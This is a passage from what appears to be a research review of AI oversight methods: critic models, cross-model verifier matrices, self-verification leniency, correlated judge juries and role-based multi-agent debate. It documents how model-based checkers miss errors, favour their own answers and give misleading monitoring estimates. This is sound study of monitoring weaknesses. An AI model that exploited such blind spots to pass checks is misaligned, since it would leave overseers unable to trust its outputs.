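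Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, then trained a critic for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just spotted it. The critic caught roughly 85% of the inserted bugs, compared with roughly 25% for paid human reviewers. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, evaluators preferred the critic's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and settings that made it find more real bugs also made it report more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

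Contractors write the inserted bugs, so a high detection rate on them doesn't show that a critic can catch the mistakes its own model family tends to make. A test of that ability needs natural errors from several models and several models to check them.

### Every model checks every model

A generator-by-verifier matrix does this systematically. Each model answers the questions as a generator, and each model then checks everyone's answers as a verifier. The cells on the diagonal, where a model checks itself, show whether it is unusually lenient towards its own mistakes. Suppose two models pass these shares of wrong answers:

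| | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 80% | 60% |
| B checks | 50% | 50% |

Model A passes more of its own errors than of model B's. B catches the two sets equally easily, so the gap isn't due to A's errors being more convincing. A is also a more lenient checker than B, but that would raise its pass rates for both sets. This leaves the explanation that A is especially lenient towards its own errors.

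Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, built such a matrix for questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or on which side a finding lies. They tested six small open models as both answerers and verifiers on five sets of questions, for a total of 180 settings (6 × 6 × 5) and 122,364 verdicts. Every answer in the matrix was wrong, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. The verifier ran in a fresh session and was not told which model had written the answer.

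All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

| Verifier | Odds of accepting its own error, relative to another model's |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
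| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |

These figures are odds ratios, not ratios of acceptance rates. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise those odds to 3.48, which means the verifier would accept 78% of its own errors. With MedGemma's ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong, perhaps because its own phrasing is natural to it. That bias would come from phrasing more than from shared blind spots. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the verifiers' preference for their own work was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the work was wrong, which suggests that phrasing is not the whole explanation.

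The models varied a lot around this average, though. Gemma's preference for its own answers was 26 points stronger when they were wrong, while MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the main test, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally. A general liking for its own answers could therefore account for most of MedGemma's effect. Either cause is bad for a protocol that uses one model in both roles, but the remedies differ. Rewriting answers in neutral wording might remove a preference for familiar phrasing, but it won't help a model that misreads the same scan twice.

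When models checked their own answers in the ordinary way, they accepted about 71% of the wrong ones. This is probably close to a worst case, because the models were small and, in a separate sample, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Better models make mistakes that are harder to see

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, built a larger matrix, with 15 models as both generators and verifiers. The text questions covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The main pattern was that verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

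Those two figures probably overstate the effect of strength alone, because Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the verifier. But the trend held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues found a plausible reason in the answers. Weak models contradicted themselves or made surface-level mistakes, while strong models more often missed a case early and then reasoned consistently from there, so nothing later in the answer looked wrong.

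Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the trend. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its recorded mistakes will be correct answers that the key marks as wrong, and a verifier is right to pass those. Faulty labels caused the same problem in the BigCodeBench debates. They seem unlikely to explain all of the fall from 68% to 17%, but they could explain part of it.

Verifiers recognised right answers less reliably on harder problems, but difficulty had no clear effect on their ability to reject wrong ones. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a correct answer. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had solved the problem incorrectly. A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average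 of the success rates on right and wrong answers) levelled off at around 65%, even for verifiers that were better at solving problems.

These models are old now, but *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found the same trend with a fixed checker. It studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every query and a verifier passes doubtful answers on to an expensive model. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the largest answering models, where the samples of wrong answers were small.

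On hard competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter student, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted only about 5%. GPT-4.1 sent 46% of all answers to the expensive model, which Rajput and colleagues argue cancels the savings the cascade was meant to provide. Most of that expense came from the student's frequent errors, and relatively little from the verifier rejecting right answers. The student was wrong 39% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would have sent on 39% of the answers. Out of every 100 answers, GPT-4.1 rejected about 37 wrong ones and 9 right ones.

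Their warning about monitoring is more convincing. In another run, they repeatedly trained the student on the expensive model's corrections. The error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. Every error that the verifier passed counted as a correct answer in the estimate. This was a single training run, so the exact error rates may not recur, but the gap is large. To measure the rate of false acceptance, a developer needs some answers checked by other means.

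### Why repeating the check helps so little

Three checks that each miss half the errors will together miss an eighth of them only if every error has the same chance of being missed. Usually some errors are much easier to catch than others, so the three checks together miss more than an eighth.

Let a be the probability that a verifier passes a particular error. If the checks are independent once the error is fixed, that error survives k checks with probability aᵏ. The share of all errors that survive is the average of this quantity, written E[aᵏ]. The tempting calculation takes the average first and then raises it to a power, (E[a])ᵏ. For k = 2 the difference between them is exactly the variance of a:

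E[a²] = (E[a])² + Var(a)

So two or more checks do worse than the simple calculation predicts whenever *a* varies at all.

Suppose a, the chance that one check misses an error, is 0.1 for half the errors and 0.9 for the other half. The average is 0.5, but three checks let through (0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 36.5% of the errors, compared with 12.5% if a were 0.5 for every error.

| Checks | Errors left, if all were equally hard to catch | Errors actually left | Share of surviving errors that the latest check passed |
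|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 82% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 90% |

The last column shows why the second check helps less than the first. The first check removes most of the easy errors, so 90% of the errors that reach the second check are hard to catch. The verifier is no worse than before, but the remaining errors are mostly ones it tends to miss.

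*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) generalizes this theory. It corrects an earlier formula by Hidayet Aksu in which every additional check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. In Han's model, each check adds less evidence than the one before. If some share w of the errors always passes, there is also a limit to the accuracy among accepted answers, however many checks are added. For example, if half the original answers are right, the verifier never rejects a right one, and w is 10%, the limit is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

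Real verifiers also reject right answers, so extra checks can do harm. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are right, and each check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The surviving answers are 69% correct after one check and peak at 79% after five, but are only 62% correct after twenty. Accuracy falls after the peak because a few wrong answers almost always pass, while hardly any right answers do. Even the first five checks reject about 82% of the right answers. That loss may be tolerable for a system that can keep generating new answers, but not for one with a single answer to check.

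The theory assumes that all checks have the same probability of passing a given error, and Han tested it only on simulated data. Measurements of real judges suggest that the basic worry is justified. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models choose the better of two responses and sampled each judge several times to form a jury. They measured ρ, the correlation between jurors' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the jurors always fail together. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of a single Qwen3 model and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of a single MiniMax model.

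For the example with 0.1 and 0.9, the same quantity is Var(a) / (E[a](1 − E[a])) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, so the example is less extreme than either family of real juries. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues measured choices between two responses, not acceptance of a model's own errors.

Correlations of this size remove most of the benefit of voting. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when they are independent, but only 70.4% when ρ = 0.7, under the model that Yang and colleagues use. That model predicted the accuracy of their same-model juries on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, while assuming independence gave an error of 7.8 points.

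Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the shared prompt may have kept the errors correlated. Han cites a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families supplied only about as much information as two independent votes. If all nine were equally correlated, the usual formula for the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), would give a correlation ρ of about 0.44. This is well below the figures for a single model sampled repeatedly, but still far from independence.

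### How a model can still find its own mistakes

A model may still be able to catch its own errors. Han also cites Ken Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output but could catch the same errors when they came from outside. Some failures of self-review therefore come from how the answer is presented to the model, not from a lack of knowledge. A critic that reads the answer in a fresh session, as somebody else's, may avoid these failures.

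But fresh sessions did not remove the leniency in the medical matrix, where the verifiers were never told who had written an answer. Hiding the answer altogether did not help much either. When Jin and colleagues gave a model the same image and question again without its earlier wrong answer, it reached the right answer only about 8% of the time. In at least three quarters of cases it repeated the old error or gave an answer compatible with it, because a second attempt at the whole problem goes wrong for the same reasons as the first.

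Their remedy, MirageCheck, has the model answer a narrower question. Suppose the accepted answer places a shadow in the left lung, and a fresh attempt at the question places it in the right. One session of the model turns this disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. Another receives only the image and that question, and records what it observes. A final session matches the observation to one of the two answers, which it receives in random order. The accepted answer stands only if the observation supports it. The fresh attempt thus determines what to check but doesn't count as evidence against the accepted answer.

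Across the five sets of questions, the models accepted 73% of wrong answers with ordinary checking and 40% with MirageCheck. They also accepted fewer right answers with MirageCheck, about 62% instead of 84% (calculated from the reported averages), so balanced accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%. When the models used the verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, ordinary checking lowered their accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck left it almost unchanged at 41.3%.

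One small experiment supports the idea that extra information helps a checker when it settles the point in dispute. Jin and colleagues asked whether a marked box lay to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it, and gave the verifier one of the box's true coordinates. The relevant coordinate raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. With the other coordinate, which was equally true but irrelevant, the share was 44%. The models still failed often, even when the coordinate they were given practically revealed the answer.

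Same-model checking works best when the checker has something to investigate. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on long office and programming tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet from a folder of files. A model made ten attempts at each task, and fresh sessions of the same model then checked them. The checkers had the source files, search tools, code execution and a library of written instructions about common faults, but not the answer key.

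VeriHarness divides the checking between two roles. A "disagreement resolver" investigates claims that differ between attempts, and a "consensus challenger" looks for faults in claims the attempts share. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, two of three reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million dollars, so a vote would choose 100 million dollars. The resolver finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that the final accounts replaced. The challenger finds that the accounts are in euros, which all three reports had missed.

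This procedure raised average scores on five benchmarks by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude, compared with a single attempt.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with files and tools, choosing an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
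| Same model with files and tools, choosing and revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Voting added little, as the jury correlations would suggest. Giving the same model access to files and tools accounted for about half of the full gain, and the divided roles and written instructions accounted for the rest. Separate sessions mattered less. With Claude, running both investigations in one session lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded one of the five benchmarks, so the grading was not fully independent of the models.

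Correlated errors also limit VeriHarness. In a sample of Claude's attempts at banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong according to the benchmark's grades. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, so choosing better among them could help a lot. Choosing with VeriHarness beat the average attempt by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer.

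The challenger had tools for examining those unanimous answers, and it never rejected a shared claim that was right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an earlier, correct result and overlooked a fault in a later step, even though the evidence was available. Instructions that told it where else to look helped, especially after the model had improved them using graded failures from other tasks. That feedback came from outside the model, so the system did not discover its blind spots entirely on its own.

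### Choosing how to separate a critic

Another remedy is to give the critic different weights. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a version that takes very little compute and needs no written critique. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the software records the probability the second model assigned to each word or word fragment. "Perplexity" is 1 divided by the typical probability, so a typical probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.01 gives 100. A perplexity of 100 suggests that the second model would have answered differently.

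They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Wang's judge-hacking experiments, to test how well this signal separates wrong answers from right ones. Guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When a model is confidently wrong, its own uncertainty is low, but another model's perplexity on the answer may still be high.

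The benefit did not depend on how much better the second model was at the questions, and Gorbett and Jana take this as a sign that different architectures are enough. In their most striking pair, Qwen-7B flagged the errors of OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.90. The two models are the same size, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%, so this result doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of accuracy. A second model also did not always help. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity was a better guide to its errors than Qwen-7B's perplexity (0.885 against 0.772). None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

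Together, these tests suggest that a critic works best when it has a specific claim to check and evidence that the proposer did not use. Running a program or looking up a source can expose an error that the critic would have made itself. The next best option is a critic with different weights, particularly when no such evidence exists, as with a scan that the critic can only look at again. Different weights don't guarantee independent errors, and a weak critic from another model may miss errors that a strong critic with the proposer's weights would find. Starting a fresh session and hiding who wrote the answer are easy and remove some of the critic's leniency, but on their own they don't help it catch the errors that it and the proposer both tend to miss. Asking the same model the same question several times is the weakest option. None of these tests varied the critic's reward, so they can't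 show whether training it to oppose the proposer would make it search more thoroughly.

A developer can compare critics before choosing one. Han shows that two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate the correlation between a critic's verdicts, provided that the errors come from the proposer the critic will review. Suppose one critic passes 40% of the proposer's known errors on a single check and 38% on both of two checks, while another passes 50% and 26%. The first looks better on a single check, but checking again with it catches few additional errors. The second lets through fewer errors over two checks, though the developer would still need to make sure that it doesn't reject too many right answers.

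## Comparisons of peer debate: do assigned roles improve the answers?

The first peer debates between language models had no assigned roles. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds the models usually settled on one answer, though the procedure didn't require it. Du and colleagues noticed that the models abandoned their own answers rather easily. With prompts that made each model keep more firmly to its own solution, the debates lasted longer and the final answers were better.

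Tian Liang and colleagues added roles in the same year, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. An affirmative side answers, a negative side tries to refute it, and a moderator draws the final answer from their exchange. The debate is meant to produce a more accurate answer, not to let a weaker judge oversee the models.

Both designs can beat a single answer from the same model. That doesn't show that the roles or even the discussion helped, because a debate runs the model many times instead of once.

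### What a debate has to beat

Suppose three agents answer a two-option question and then revise their answers twice, which takes nine model calls. If the model is right 60% of the time and its answers are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. A debate that reaches 70% is therefore 10 points better than a single answer and 5 points better than a vote among its own three opening answers, but 3 points worse than a vote among nine independent answers, which takes the same number of calls. One model's real answers share many errors, so voting helps less than this, and researchers have to run the vote instead of calculating its accuracy.

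Equalising the number of calls still gives debate an advantage, because each later call processes the other agents' answers as well as the question. A stricter comparison equalises tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit and colleagues recorded tokens, cost and time per question alongside accuracy. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Smit's group found debate can do worse than self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and keeps the most common.

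*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups *Debate or Vote* (Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li, 2025) with several studies which conclude that debate among identical agents amounts to averaging unless something pulls the agents towards the right answer. For example, if 60 of 100 agents are right, and in one round 10 of them switch to the wrong answer while 10 wrong agents switch to the right one, 20 answers have changed but accuracy is still 60%. Assigned roles are worth using only if they make switches to the right answer more common than switches away from it.

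### Who plays which role, and who speaks last

The case for matching models to roles rests largely on work by Zhang and colleagues, who improved Liang's three-role debate on GPQA's science questions by reassigning models to roles for each question. They also tested a second protocol, in which each role is a method of reasoning. One agent works step by step, another starts from a general principle, and a third writes a program. On the same questions, this protocol scored 58.93% when Claude played every role, between 53.57% and 60.27% with three random assignments of models to roles, and 66.29% when models were assigned to roles for each question. Claude answering once, alone, scored 44.42%.

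These are large gains, but with three candidates and three roles, the trial speeches and reviews take 18 calls before the debate begins. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over the same number of answers. (The abstract also claims gains of up to 74.8% over teams made of one model, whereas the largest in the published science results is about 33% in relative terms.)

The procedure may also owe some of its success to picking good answers in advance, and only some to finding the model best suited to refuting or moderating. One of the reviewers' criteria for the affirmative role is whether the speech reaches the right answer by valid steps. In one example, a reviewer gives a speech with a mistake 3 out of 5 and a correct one 5 out of 5, and the model that wrote the correct speech gets the role. All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output vary little between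 runs, so the winner will probably give much the same speech again in the debate.

No one kind of role is reliably better than another. On questions about everyday photographs, the Pixtral model scored 70.25% alone, 62.24% when it played the affirmative, the negative and the moderator, and 70.94% when the roles were reasoning methods. On visual mathematics problems, however, both Pixtral and Claude did better with opposed sides than with reasoning methods.

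Speaking order matters as well. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different viewpoints and varied the order in which they spoke. Letting the agent with the correct viewpoint speak last improved performance by up to 22%. This strategy, which they call "Truth Last", requires already knowing the answer that the debate is meant to find, so the 22% is better read as a measure of how much order alone can change the result. An experimenter who always lets the critic speak last could easily mistake the effect of speaking last for an effect of the critic's role.

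For questions whose answer is unknown, the paper proposes a substitute that measures how far independent roles agree and treats the viewpoint with the most agreement as the truth. It reports consistent improvements in tests on nine models. But the substitute uses much the same information as a vote, so it should also be unreliable when most of the agents share a mistake.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

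In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of role prompts from that of discussion. They had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and compared the results with human scores. In the main protocol, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored each text independently, then exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores. In the symmetric version, both judges had the same neutral prompt. Except in one side experiment, the same model played both judges.

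The table gives two measures, averaged over the six models. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The rank correlation is 1 if the models put the texts in the same order as the humans and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Protocol | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, essays | Rank correlation, summaries |
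|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Two neutral judges, discussing | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.451 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, discussing | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.409 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.417 |

Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the role prompts, and they are right if damage is measured by the size of the errors. On essays, discussion added 0.09 to the error when the judges were neutral and 0.29 when one was strict and the other lenient. On summaries, neutral discussion added almost nothing.

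Discussion accounted for most of the harm to the essay rankings. The correlation fell by 0.053 when two neutral judges discussed the essays and by 0.080 when the judges had opposed roles. Adding a constant to every score can correct a uniformly harsh judge, but it can't repair a ranking. The strict judge working alone was roughly uniform in its harshness and ranked the essays about as well as the neutral judge did.

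When a strict and a lenient judge discussed their scores, the resulting average was below the midpoint of the scores they gave alone. On essays, the strict judge alone averaged 2.73 and the lenient judge 3.57, for a midpoint of 3.15. After discussion, the average was 2.90, further from the human average of 3.49. On summaries, the midpoint was 3.95, close to the neutral judge's 3.94, and the average after discussion was 3.83. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell especially sharply, from an average essay score of 3.08 before the first exchange to 2.45 after the last.

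Compared with the neutral judge, the lenient prompt raised summary scores by 0.29 and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26. Both prompts therefore worked, and the strict judge then prevailed in the debate. Song and colleagues report that the lenient prompt moved scores only about a tenth as far as the strict one, but only because they measure both from the human average.

The wording of the prompts may have helped the strict judge win. For essays, the revision prompt requires the lenient judge to lower any high score it gave without evidence, but only permits the strict judge to raise scores that were too harsh. The instructions for summaries are more even, and the final scores for summaries fell less far below the midpoint. Song and colleagues tested only one version of the roles, so this explanation remains a guess.

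Hiding the numerical scores and letting the judges exchange only their reasons raised the error to 1.040 on essays and 0.994 on summaries, so the judges were not simply anchoring on each other's numbers. Using different models for the two roles also gave worse results on essays than Gemma-3-27B alone, which had an error of 0.528. The error was 1.143 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma as the lenient one, and 0.746 with the roles swapped.

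Results differed considerably between models, which the averages don't show. Strict and lenient roles more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error on essays but made no difference to Gemma-3-27B's. On both tasks, Qwen3.5-27B did better with two neutral judges than with one. Essay scores are partly a matter of taste, and a debate about a fact might go differently.

### Compliant and combative personas

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates on questions with definite answers. They wrote eight persona prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that thinks for itself and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. Two agents, each given one of these personas or a plain prompt with no persona, debated for five rounds in every possible combination. There were 45 combinations when both agents ran on the same model and 81 when they ran on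 different ones.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model Qwen3-32B scored 85.50% alone.

| Two agents, no judge | No persona | Worst personas | Best personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama 3.3-70B | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

Even the best personas did worse than one model answering once. For the two Qwen agents, the best of 45 combinations beat the plain prompt by a quarter of a point, or about three questions on the test. Yao and colleagues picked that combination using the same questions they scored it on, so a gain that small could easily be luck.

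They advise mixing peacemakers with troublemakers instead of making every agent combative. The results are stronger evidence against pairing two peacemakers than against pairing two troublemakers. Two peacemakers did badly, as one would expect if agents abandon right answers to keep the peace. But when Qwen debated Llama, the best pair on CommonsenseQA was two troublemakers. Personas made more difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, where the best and worst persona pairings for Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart.

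Adding a judge helped more than adjusting the personas. Two Qwen agents with a Qwen judge scored 86.65% on CommonsenseQA, and on MMLU-Pro adding the judge raised their score from 66.60% to 71.10%. The judge's own persona made little difference. Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties, because two agents who still disagree have no majority, and any way of choosing between their answers will get some of those questions right. When the two Qwen agents began with different answers and one was right, the judge chose correctly 59% of the time on CommonsenseQA, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

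Adding a third Qwen agent instead of a judge, with no assigned roles, gave a slightly higher score on MMLU-Pro, 72.10%. Yao and colleagues did not test a plain vote among the same number of Qwen answers as the debates used, so the discussion may not explain that score either.

### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Chen and colleagues compared three sets of debate instructions for finding mistakes, the usual job of critics. Pairs of models examined GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task and had to decide whether each response contained an error. In competitive debate, the debaters argued for opposite verdicts before a judge. In consensus debate, they revised their verdicts towards agreement. In collaborative debate, which Chen and colleagues designed, each debater had instructions to supply evidence the other had missed, concede correct points and check its own claims. Software checked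 the debaters' quotations against the source, and a judge then decided. The judge always ran on the same model as the first debater.

The protocols were scored with F2, which combines recall (the share of faulty responses caught) with precision (the share of flagged responses that are faulty) and gives recall more weight. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as the two models and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the average was 56.4 for competitive debate, 85.0 for consensus and 86.3 for collaboration. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2, and a vote between the two models scored 81.5.

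F2 favors checkers that flag many responses. If 60% of the responses are faulty, a checker that flags every one without reading them scores 88. The published F1 and F2 scores are enough to calculate recall and precision for each task. These are the results for the same pair on the task where collaboration helped most, which was judging whether GPT-4 had correctly classified questions as answerable.

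| Method | Faulty responses caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 78% | 64% |
| Vote between the two models | 75% | 64% |
| Competitive debate | 37% | 73% |
| Consensus debate | 85% | 65% |
| Collaborative debate | 90% | 65% |

Competitive debate missed most of the faults, but the responses it flagged were faulty more often than those flagged by any other setup. Collaborative debate caught more faults with no loss of precision, though about a third of the responses it flagged were not faulty. If around 65% of the responses were faulty, flagging extra responses at random would have had much the same effect. The table therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object.

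Competitive debate can also sharply lower scores on other measures. On school arithmetic, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 16 calls, it scored 56.4%, compared with 90.8% for Qwen alone and 90.6% for collaborative debate. The collapse in error detection, however, was partly due to the judge. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as first debater and judge, competitive debate rose from 56.4 to 80.2 with the same two models taking part.

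This is one of the few studies that match budgets across methods. At about 14,700 tokens per response, collaborative debate still scored higher on F2 than a vote among 14 samples from either model. Voting across both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Over ten repeated runs, the debate beat the better single model by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.1 with Llama. The advantage shrank when one partner was much weaker. Equal budgets don't remove the doubt about F2, because a vote can't make a panel more likely to object than its members are.

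Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect competition to fail. If the judge ignores the debaters, they gain nothing by being informative, and if they write nothing informative, the judge is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible in a free-form contest where debaters can make any claim without penalty. The protocols of judged debate theory are meant to avoid it through rules that let the judge check a claim. Chen and colleagues rank collaboration above consensus and consensus above competition, but their definitions take the worst equilibrium for competition and the best equilibrium for the other two, so the ranking follows almost directly from that choice. They also assume that collaborators aim to be informative, which a prompt can't guarantee.

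### Ability and evidence

In Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, no agent had a special role. Teams of agents solved puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents proposed a full solution, discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers and voted.

| Characters in the puzzle | Team's vote before debate | Team's vote after debate | Average member before | Average member after |
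|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The gain of 52 points is far larger than any reported in the role studies, but the team started from an oddly low score. Before the debate, its vote was much less accurate than its average member. The standard team had one strong model and two weaker ones, and the software voted on each character separately, so the weaker models could outvote the strong one on a single character and make the whole solution wrong. Debate also had every agent re-examine the characters one by one. An agent doing this alone might have improved a great deal too, but Wu and colleagues report no such baseline.

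Their comparison between teams is more useful. Teams with stronger models did better at every difficulty level, and mixing different strong models helped a little. Neither a second pass through the characters nor visible confidence ratings made a significant difference. Larger teams did better, but the added fourth member was the strongest available model, so the benefit may come from its ability.

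The weaker models were also bad at resisting a wrong majority. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the standard team, did so only 3.6% of the time. When the majority was right, every model kept or reached the right answer more than 97% of the time, so a weak agent in such a team adds very little after its first vote.

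In a broader comparison, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran debates on 7,300 tasks and used the same questions to compare set-ups that differed in one respect. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often the group failed. Neither did organizing them in a hierarchy, although this reduced flip-flopping between answers. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several sources.

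The difference is large, though the comparison isn't quite fair to roles, since retrieval supplies the facts those questions ask for. It does suggest that designers should first make sure the agents have the evidence they need, because changing their roles won't supply it.

Roles should have a better chance when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. Mansuri and colleagues built a task like this. All the agents read a shared briefing that favours the wrong answer, and each also holds private clues that point to the right answer only when combined. Discussion can help here in a way that voting can't, because sampling more answers doesn't give agents the clues they lack. The harder baseline to beat is a single model that has all the clues. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which single models with enough information matched or beat debate.

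### When a minority can turn the group

Mansuri and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model of why some discussions correct a wrong majority and others don't. Each agent holds a private answer and, in every round, sees public statements from several others. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer. Otherwise, with probability c, it repeats the majority's answer instead of stating its own.

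An agent that repeats the majority's answer also adopts it privately with probability a, the internalisation rate. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider, and is more likely to when more of the statements it sees contradict that answer. Let ρ be the probability that it reconsiders when all the other agents disagree. An agent that reconsiders ends up right with probability r and wrong with probability 1 − r, so the net correction rate is g = ρ(2r − 1).

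A few right agents can turn a group that is almost entirely wrong only if the withholding rate is below

c* = g / (g + a)

If a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then g = 1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.6, and c* = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. To see where this comes from, suppose 100 agents are right in a much larger group that is otherwise wrong, and they withhold the right answer 40% of the time. Forty of them repeat the wrong answer, and 20 of those come to hold it. The other 60 state the right answer. Everyone they see disagrees, so they all reconsider, and a fifth of them, 12, end up wrong. Their 60 statements also cause about 60 wrong agents to reconsider, and 80% of those, 48, end up right. The number of right agents is now 100 − 20 − 12 + 48 = 116.

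| Withholding rate | Lost after withholding | Lost after speaking | Won over | Right agents, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 12 | 48 | 116 |
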